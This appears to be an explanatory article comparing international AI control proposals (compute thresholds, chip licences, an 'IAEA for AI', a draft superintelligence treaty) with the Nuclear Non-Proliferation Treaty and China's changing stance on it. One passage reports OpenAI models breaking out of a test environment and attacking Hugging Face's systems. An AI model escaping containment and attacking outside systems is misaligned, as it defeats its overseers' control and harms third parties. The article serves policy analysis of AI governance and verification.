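# Chinese comparisons between international AI control proposals and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

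## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA and China's place in both

Several proposals for international control of artificial intelligence (AI) are modelled on the control of nuclear energy. They include an inspection agency (often called an "IAEA for AI"), licences for developers and limits on computing power. Some Chinese scholars and commentators see in these proposals a division between states like the one in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The NPT recognizes five states, including China, as lawful holders of nuclear weapons and prohibits all its other members from acquiring them. Other Chinese experts draw on the same history to argue for applying some of the existing controls on nuclear material to AI.

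Few Chinese texts on AI appear to name the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Complaints about monopoly, hegemony and exclusive clubs are far more common, and a reader thinking about nuclear history can easily mistake them for references to the treaty. Judging such texts requires knowing what the NPT requires of which states, how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) differs from it, and how China moved from denouncing the treaty to defending it.

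### What the treaty requires, and of whom

Article IX.3 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or another nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. That cutoff fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. The other articles depend on this definition, which lists no countries and sets no test of good conduct. Five states met it: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China. A state that exploded its first device afterwards, as India did in 1974, can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

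Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from assisting, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. It does not stop the nuclear-weapon states from keeping, improving or adding to their own arsenals. Article II places much tighter limits on the non-nuclear-weapon states, which may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

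Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept its safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the agency uses to check nuclear material. The safeguards cover all such material in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere, and serve only to verify that none is diverted from peaceful uses to weapons. The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to open their own facilities in this way. However, Article III.2 bars all members, including nuclear-weapon states, from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material.

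In return, the treaty promises the non-nuclear-weapon states access to nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", provided that they respect Articles I and II. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with regard for the needs of developing regions. Article III.3 supports this by requiring that safeguards not hamper a member's economic or technological development. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at the lowest possible charge. On disarmament, Article VI commits every member to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

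Critics of the treaty usually start from the difference between Article II and Article VI. A non-nuclear-weapon state gives up nuclear weapons from the day it joins, and inspectors check its nuclear material. A nuclear-weapon state must negotiate on disarmament, but Article VI sets no deadline or intermediate steps and provides for no inspections. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member then on the IAEA's board, so any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can block it. The treaty left its duration to be decided by a conference after twenty-five years, and on 11 May 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely, keeping the two classes of member.

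Article X allows any member, whether or not it is a nuclear-weapon state, to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The withdrawing state must explain those events to the other members and to the UN Security Council.

### An older agency with its own statute

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the United Nations in December 1953. Its statute opened for signature on 26 October 1956, and the agency began work in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT. Its purposes also differ from the treaty's. Under Article II of the statute, the agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. Most of its functions in the statute are promotional, such as supplying materials and equipment,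 arranging exchanges of scientists and setting safety standards. The statute also provides for a stock of nuclear material contributed by members, which the agency would spread geographically so that no one country or region held large amounts.

Under the IAEA's statute, safeguards depend on consent. The agency applies them to projects that it assists, to arrangements between states at the parties' request, and to a state's own activities at that state's request. Once safeguards apply, Article XII allows the agency to examine the design of a reactor, demand operating records and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" that the safeguards cover. If the inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to remedy the breach and must inform all members, the Security Council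 and the General Assembly. It can also cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials.

The IAEA's statute does not divide members into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Article IV.C bases the agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members", and each member has one vote in the General Conference. Members are less equal on the Board of Governors, where the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference then elects another twenty-two. Designation depends on technical development, including the production of raw materials such as uranium, so a country with a large civil nuclear industry and no nuclear weapons can be among the ten. Each Board member has one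 vote and no veto, and most decisions need only a simple majority.

Article III of the NPT gave the IAEA, which already existed, a new task. The agency's statute had left safeguards to each state's request. The treaty made them mandatory for non-nuclear-weapon states and left them optional for the five nuclear-weapon states. IAEA inspectors now work under both arrangements, which probably explains why people so often treat the agency and the treaty as one thing.

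Someone who calls for an "IAEA for AI" may mean a body like the IAEA as conceived in 1956, which spreads a technology, sets standards and inspects where governments agree to it. A listener may hear "NPT for AI", in which a few countries keep the right to build the most powerful systems and everyone else must accept a ban and inspectors. Both readings can be consistent with the history, because creating an agency does not settle who has to submit to inspection. In the nuclear case, the NPT settled that by dividing its members into two classes. Proposals for an AI agency differ on who would be inspected, and other arms treaties show that one rule can apply to all members. If a proposal leaves the question open, a suspicious reader may assume that it would follow the NPT.

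### China: from outsider to recognized nuclear-weapon state

China set out its position on nuclear control before it had a bomb. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial nuclear test ban, which China condemned that month as a fraud. On 2 August, according to a history by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Premier Zhou Enlai wrote to all heads of government proposing a conference on the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. China exploded its first device on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, justified the test as an answer to American "nuclear blackmail" and called self-defence "the inalienable right of every sovereign state". The NPT, four years later, also used the word "inalienable", but for a much narrower right, the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

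The General Assembly approved the text of the NPT on 12 June 1968. Four states voted against it (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and twenty-one abstained, including France, India, Brazil and Argentina, according to the list of votes printed in the IAEA's bulletin that year. The People's Republic had no vote because the government in Taipei held China's seat until 1971. A commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, dated 13 June, described the treaty as "something imposed on the non-nuclear states to bind them hand and foot". It cited a proverb about magistrates who may burn down houses while common people may not even light lamps, and accused Washington and Moscow of wanting the rest of the world to accept their "nuclear monopoly" for ever.

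Beneath its Cultural Revolution rhetoric, the commentary makes three specific objections, and the treaty's text supports most of what they claim. The first is that the two superpowers could go on producing and stockpiling weapons, which Article I permits. The second is that they did not promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons against states without them, and none of the treaty's eleven articles contains such a promise. The third, that the treaty restricted the peaceful use of atomic energy, is weaker because Article IV protects that use, although Article III requires inspections only for non-nuclear-weapon states. The commentator did not mention that China would qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, having exploded a device more than two years before the cut-off date, which would have undermined his argument.

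China declined to join the NPT for more than two decades. In *What is nuclear order?*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jiang Tianjiao (2026), an associate professor at Fudan University's development institute in Shanghai, writes that China had faced American nuclear coercion in the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crisis of the 1950s and a Soviet nuclear threat in the 1960s, and saw the treaty as a tool of the two superpowers' hegemony.

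China joined the IAEA in 1984, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's treaty list, *In the Nuclear Field*, records a safeguards agreement, signed in September 1988 and in force a year later, and China's accession to the NPT in March 1992. For about eight years, China belonged to the IAEA and accepted some of its inspections while staying outside the treaty. Chinese officials of that period readily treated the two as separate institutions.

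Accounts of why Beijing changed its mind differ in emphasis. *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, says China came to realize in the 1980s that the treaty benefits world peace and development. Jiang's less flattering but more useful explanation is that China wanted to integrate into the international system, saw the spread of nuclear weapons as a threat to its own peaceful development, was losing diplomatic standing by staying out, and did not expect global disarmament soon. Foreign pressure also played a part. In 1991, during a visit by the Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, Beijing announced that it would join. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* noted that getting China to sign had been a major goal of a senior American official's trip that June, and recalled Western worries that Chinese help to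 nuclear research in some developing countries could contribute to the spread of weapons.

China did not fully agree with the treaty when it joined. In an interview archived by the Wilson Center (2016), the diplomat Sha Zukang recalled that China issued a statement of reservations on accession, which he misdated to 1993. He said many people thought the treaty discriminatory, and he himself spoke of "a small imbalance" between the responsibilities of nuclear and non-nuclear states, which is much milder language than China used in 1968.

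Since 1992 China has had the advantages of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. In its latest national report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has submitted 30 nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards, including power reactors and an enrichment plant. It adds that China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's powers of inspection. This is more than the NPT requires of China, but China chose which facilities to submit, a choice that non-nuclear-weapon states do not have. The ministry also urges countries outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states as soon as possible, which upholds the treaty's rule that only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states.

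Chinese officials now strongly support the treaty in public. In May 2026 a conference to review the NPT ended without agreement on a final document. Shen Jian, then China's disarmament ambassador, told the closing session that upholding the treaty serves the interests of all its members (Xinhua, *China says upholding non-proliferation treaty serves common interests of all*, 2026). Three days later, when asked about the outcome, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said of the treaty that China "supports safeguarding its universality, effectiveness and authority" (Xinhua, *NPT remains cornerstone of international nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime*, 2026). A year earlier, the Chinese delegation had credited the NPT with an "irreplaceable contribution" to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement on Nuclear Non-proliferation by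 Delegation of China*, 2025).

Chinese officials now complain about double standards instead. In Global Times' *China calls for high vigilance against Japan's negative moves* (2026), Shen says the "double standards" of certain countries undermine the confidence of non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty and in IAEA safeguards. His examples include the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. In October his successor, Li Chijiang, called double standards the greatest challenge to the non-proliferation regime and insisted that preventing proliferation must not undermine developing countries' right to peaceful use, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Officials also still use the older language of nuclear monopoly. The ministry's national report says China built its weapons partly to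 "break the nuclear monopoly", and in Global Times' *China will not accept US’ hypocritical approach* (2026) the Chinese delegation accuses the United States of being bent on strengthening its own monopoly.

In 1968, China used "monopoly" to mean the privilege of the two powers that had drafted the NPT, and it objected to the treaty itself. Today it uses the word for American superiority among the nuclear-weapon states, which include China, and accuses others of violating the treaty. In its national report, China calls on all nuclear-weapon states to fulfil Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, and to undertake publicly not to seek permanent possession of nuclear weapons. It also argues that asking China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia at this stage would be neither fair nor realistic, because its arsenal is so much smaller.

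Scholars have more freedom to criticize the structure itself. Jiang writes that the NPT regime gives formal standing to a "hierarchical distinction" between states with and without nuclear weapons, although the UN Charter treats all states as sovereign equals. He adds that Global South countries have long criticized the treaty as discriminatory. He does not want China to leave the treaty, and his proposals rely on the hierarchy he criticizes, since they begin with a summit of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, to which those five would invite the other nuclear-armed states.

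The NPT gives China a privileged place, and the Chinese government calls it a cornerstone of international security. Yet some Chinese authors use the treaty, or foreign observers believe they use it, as a warning of what international control of AI might become. One reason may be that China spent the treaty's first twenty-two years outside it, and people who fear exclusion from a future AI regime can draw on what Beijing said then. Another may be that a country can value a treaty it has joined and still object to a new one whose admission rules it does not control. Both explanations assume that these authors are talking about the NPT, which needs to be established first.

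### Explicit and implied comparison

A comparison is explicit when a text about AI names the NPT or its two classes of state, and implied when the text complains of monopoly, hegemony or exclusive clubs in AI without naming the NPT. An explicit comparison is the author's own and can be checked for accuracy, but an implied one is the reader's inference and may be wrong.

Implied comparisons are easy to misread because the words in question are not specific to the treaty. The ministry's national report opens by deploring "hegemonism and bullying" in world politics generally, long before it discusses the duties of nuclear-weapon states. A Chinese diplomat who objects to an AI monopoly may be thinking of the 1968 treaty, or may be using the standard language of Chinese foreign policy. An implied comparison is therefore good evidence that an author fears exclusion, but weak evidence that the author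 has the NPT in mind.

Some texts mention both subjects but fit neither definition. Jiang discusses AI in his essay on the nuclear order, but his concern is that it could help an attacker find hidden missiles or shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. He does not compare rules for AI with those of the NPT. The national report mentions AI when it recalls that the Chinese and American presidents agreed in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. A proposal to copy the IAEA for AI counts as a comparison with the NPT only if its author also brings in the treaty or its two classes of states, because the agency's statute contains neither.

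In a paragraph of the national report on emerging science and technology, the ministry warns against turning non-proliferation into a "decoupling" tool, a pretext for export controls and unilateral sanctions that cut countries off from technology. It adds that China and like-minded countries first put a resolution on peaceful uses of technology to the UN General Assembly in 2021, and that the Assembly adopted it again in 2024 by a large majority. The ministry's argument extends Article IV's right to peaceful use from nuclear energy to technology in general. It could easily cover AI chips, but the paragraph does not mention AI. The ministry objects to how some governments use non-proliferation, not to the division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

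## The proposals for an AI agency, licences and compute thresholds

Since 2023, Western companies, scholars and former officials have proposed several forms of international control over AI. Some would bind companies, while others would bind states. Several proposals leave open who would run the agency, but the most detailed would give the United States and China a veto each. Some include an explicit comparison with the NPT, and others mention only the IAEA.

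Most of the proposals rely on compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies.

### The agency proposals of 2023

The phrase "IAEA for AI" spread in large part because of *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post published on 22 May 2023 by three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and by superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards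 and restrict deployment.

The founders did not give a figure for the threshold, say which governments would control the authority, or offer anything in return to the projects bound by the rules. Projects below the threshold would be exempt from licences and audits, and each country would decide what an AI may say. The threshold would distinguish between projects without creating separate classes of state. However, the founders suggested that companies could first adopt parts of the future rules voluntarily, and that individual countries could follow. If the international authority came last, it would probably inherit rules shaped by the leading developers, most of which were American.

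Licences became part of the debate the same month. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) reports that Senator Peter Welch told Altman at a US Senate hearing that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence and that AI systems should need one too. Altman called it "a great analogy". The analogy has little to do with the NPT, because national regulators issue reactor licences, and countries require them whether or not they have nuclear weapons.

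UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an IAEA-like body soon after OpenAI's post, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His support gave the idea standing outside the industry, but he proposed no design, and only governments could have founded such an agency. He also recommended a high-level advisory body on AI. That body's interim report of December 2023, which Kamel quotes, described a "distributed-CERN" for AI, named after the European physics laboratory shared by its member states. CERN pools research but does not carry out inspections as the IAEA does, so the advisory body was already moving away from the IAEA as a model.

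In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison proposed that AI arms control begin with the United States and China, which they called the only "AI superpowers". In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) urged Presidents Biden and Xi to meet, compare their views of the risks and set up an advisory group of scientists. Formal negotiations would follow, at first among countries with advanced AI programmes, and would aim to create an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA. They set no threshold and did not say what countries outside the first group would receive for accepting rules written without them.

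Kissinger and Allison explicitly and approvingly compared AI control with the NPT. They described Washington and Moscow as "duopolists" with a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from states that could threaten them, and the NPT as the centrepiece of the regime they built. Beijing's commentators had made much the same observation in 1968, but as an accusation. Under the 2023 proposal, China would be one of the two founders of the AI regime.

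American export controls complicated that offer. In October 2022 the United States had banned exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* argued that Washington was unlikely to win Beijing's help in building a non-proliferation system while enforcing controls aimed at China.

By November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had drafted a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), that would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows principles from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier proposal for an AI safety treaty. The chemical convention is a significant model because, unlike the NPT, it bans the weapons for every member. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a related draft by Miotti and Wasil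 would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold.

### Chip licences against "rogue actors"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) moved the emphasis from an agency to control of hardware. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes deterrence among the great powers, nonproliferation aimed at dangerous actors, and economic and military competitiveness.

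"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that deterrence would restrain the great powers without a treaty. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by espionage and cyberattack and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on the model of mutual assured destruction. Each rival, rather than an agency, would judge when a project has gone too far. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections from one another, and agreed inspections would reduce the risk that someone attacks a harmless data centre.

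The nonproliferation strand targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Under it, governments would treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Firms with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or relocation. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, helped by tamper-evident cameras. This licence applies to selling a chip, whereas the one discussed in the Senate in 2023 applied to building an AI system. The seller gets a lawful market, but the policy offers the states it shuts out nothing comparable to the NPT's promise of peaceful technology.

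Hendrycks and colleagues compare their policy with the NPT, which they say "united powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands". This describes only part of the treaty, whose restrictions fall mostly on governments without nuclear weapons.

China appears in the paper both as one of the great powers whose rivalry deterrence is meant to stabilize and as the destination in an example of chip smuggling. In that example, a facility in Singapore buys chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask whether China belongs with the states that run the controls or the states the controls are meant to stop.

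### A draft agreement with two vetoes

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wrote the most complete text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They modelled its preamble on the NPT's and discussed that treaty article by article. They defined superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and their first article forbids every member to develop it. Unlike the NPT, the draft allows no member to hold the banned technology, so the United States and China would face the same prohibition as everyone else.

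The draft divides training runs into three bands by compute. Members may not allow any run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models. The ceiling is deliberately low. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP to train, and that 50 to 100 models were above the ceiling by mid-2025. People could go on using those models, so countries with the most capable ones would keep an advantage that others could no longer match.

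The agreement shares power much less equally than it applies the ban. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus and appoints the head of a technical body that runs inspections and proposes changes to the thresholds. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council may add members, and Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to bargain for seats. They write that the council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA and gives none of its members a veto. With two permanent members who can each block a decision, the council is closer to the UN Security Council.

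Members could keep using current AI, pursue applications such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and have lawful access to chips. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, a real gain for China under present American export policy. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the consensus of the council, after an assessment of the risk that the recipient might divert it or leave the agreement. Washington could therefore keep blocking the machines that China needs to make advanced chips itself, and Beijing could block sales to third countries.

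States outside the agreement would fare worse than states outside the NPT do. The draft denies them AI chips and the means to make chips. Members could also impose sanctions or, if a state pursued superintelligence anyway, take stronger measures to disrupt its work. To justify this, the proposal cites India, Pakistan and Israel, which acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea, which did so after leaving it. It argues that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a thermonuclear war.

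Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would take part much as it does in nuclear matters. It is not a member of the NPT but considers itself bound by it, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The paper concedes that there is no political will for its agreement and that the agreement would give up America's lead. It proposes reaching the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

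### Proposals from 2026

Support for international control grew in 2026, and the proposals changed. Miotti, who had argued only for a cap, urges governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A prohibition that applied to everyone would have no equivalent of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, although governments would still have to decide who checks compliance.

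In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the organization that enforces the chemical weapons ban, name nuclear weapons and infectious diseases among the global risks that governments have managed before. The nuclear precedent could refer to the NPT or to other instruments.

Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have also proposed an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI, along with common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release and independent evaluations, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The duty to assess a model before release would naturally fall on its developer, wherever the developer is based. Finland and Norway are both non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so the demand for inspection comes from countries that accept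 it in the nuclear field, the opposite of what one would expect from a great-power cartel.

Two other initiatives would directly affect American companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US law to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules, according to allAfrica's *The World Needs a 'Global Ai Cop' Before It Is Too Late*. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for a global slowdown, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

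### Four jobs for a compute threshold

A threshold can be used to require a developer to report, to require a developer to get permission, to set a limit that nobody may exceed, or to restrict what one country may sell to another. A number that is harmless as a reporting threshold can be severe as a limit.

Existing laws mostly use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra safety and reporting duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to train the model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and require large developers above it to publish safety plans and report serious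 incidents.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure, requiring companies to inform the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, but the figure survives in state law. None of these laws, European or American, divides countries into classes, so a Chinese company that puts a model on the European market faces the same 10^25 threshold as an American one.

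The clearest example of a licence is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which requires inspectors to approve training runs in its middle band before they start. Runs above its ceiling of 10^24 are banned. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that international drafts tend to set lower thresholds than national laws. This draft's ceiling is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's. Some models that a company can lawfully develop in the EU after notifying the Commission would be illegal everywhere under the draft.

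A training threshold counts the total operations in a run, while American chip export controls have been based mainly on what one chip can do per second. Their measure, total processing performance, is the chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, Scher and colleagues give a speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which produces a score of 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores about 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which US rules of October 2023 began to restrict many chips. Biden's AI diffusion rule would have extended export limits to the trained parameters of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it before it took effect.

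Only this last job involves treating countries differently, and it is already being applied to China. CyberScoop, an American cybersecurity news site, described the October 2022 chip ban as a preview of what an international regime to control AI might look like. A reader in Beijing could take that literally, as a regime in which one government sets a limit that another must comply with.

### The same threshold on different chips

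Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips in large clusters spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic calculation assumes that they reach about 35% of their peak speed. Over the 100 days, each chip then does as much work as it would in 3.02 million seconds at peak speed. For an H100, that is about 3 x 10^21 operations, so the developer would need about 33,000 of them.

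Published specifications put the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H100's speed. The Chinese chip in the calculation is Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading domestic alternative in 2025, which analysts have put at about 780 trillion. Washington has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times, so the H20 shows the effect of a restriction, not necessarily what Chinese firms can buy today.

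| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | Chips for 10^24 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 33,000 | about 330 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | about 42,000 | about 420 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 223,000 | about 2,200 |

A developer limited to H20s needs nearly seven times as many chips as one with H100s. With the same 33,000 chips, its run would take almost two years. Its electricity bill would also be higher. At the usual ratings of 700 watts for an H100 and 400 for an H20, the chips alone would draw about 23 megawatts in the H100 cluster and 89 in the larger H20 cluster. The Ascend figures are somewhat optimistic, because they assume that Huawei's chips reach the same 35% in practice and that enough of them are available.

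Whether a compute threshold is fair depends on what it is used for. A ceiling of 10^26 operations would restrain American developers first, since they can reach it more easily, and a country with weaker chips might welcome it. A threshold that sets how much computing everyone may still use would burden that country instead. If two countries had an equal right to train models with up to 10^24 operations, the one with restricted chips would spend much more on every permitted run. A threshold for membership of a governing council would be harder still on that country, because reaching the qualifying level would cost it more.

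The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a more direct example. It requires members to place any cluster larger than 16 "H100-equivalents" in a declared facility open to inspection. A cluster exceeds the limit if it has either more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. The H20 is slower than the H100 but has more memory, 96 gigabytes compared with 80. Fourteen H20s would therefore exceed the memory limit with only about 13% of the computing speed of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues included memory to stop developers from spreading a forbidden run across many small clusters. As drafted, the rule would also bring much weaker Chinese facilities under inspection. Negotiators could correct this by giving slower chips a larger memory allowance.

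### Western objections to the nuclear model

Many Western specialists think the nuclear model does not suit AI at all, mainly because AI has no close equivalent to nuclear materials. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is mostly software, which anyone can copy. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel" that works only because its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Chips come closest to such a material in AI, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced ones to China, and Chinese companies may in time make their own.

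Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime a cartel, as a Chinese critic might, but they do so to explain why the model would fail for AI, not to complain that the regime is unjust.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, most of them commercial, and that its strategic value increases gradually. Having a nuclear weapon at all, even an old one, changes a state's position in the world, whereas a somewhat better AI model is only somewhat more useful. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting lead, and most of the proposals address this case. If they are right about ordinary AI, treaty drafters would struggle to find an event, like a nuclear test, whose date could determine which states may lawfully hold the technology.

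Afina and Lewis added in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI. That point is now weaker than the rest of their case. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Common Dreams recounts. The incident makes loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical, though it does not prove that AI could end humanity.

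Both pairs of critics would still regulate AI. They prefer bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews products before sale; the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards; or a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. None of these bodies decides which countries may hold a technology.

A much harder line comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative defence think tank in Virginia. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreement with China because they expect Beijing to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also say that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no visible change for an inspector to find.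 They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, software, cloud access and talent instead. They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing the argument about counting.

The usual reply to these objections is that inspectors would count chips and would not need to examine software. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that algorithms and data are intangible, while chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told CyberScoop that controlling hardware was an imperfect form of governance but "the best one we have available". Kissinger and Allison granted that warheads are countable and AI is essentially conceptual, but they too singled out large-scale computing capacity for regulators to monitor.

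Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Their own limit is 16, so the agreement would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and honest domestic policing for the smallest clusters.

Counting chips also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Kamel compares the problem with the "significant quantities" that guide IAEA inspectors, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly, but the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^24 model with about 1.2 x 10^22 operations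 after four years, close to the level their draft leaves free of any oversight. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. Restricting research would be much more intrusive, and inspectors could not verify it by counting.

Kamel concludes that caps and export controls need a political exchange to support them. He warns against letting exclusive clubs like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, act in isolation from other countries. He calls for a "grand bargain" modelled on the NPT's, with transparency and a plan for sharing the benefits. Most of the earlier Western proposals contain little about sharing the benefits.

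Dodge and Hochberg also rely on counting chips more than their argument suggests. They say that inspection of AI is impossible, yet they want strict controls on chips "already in the wild", and enforcing those controls would require knowing where the chips are. They object to sharing that information with China under a treaty, when the United States could use it alone.

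## Chinese government statements and state media

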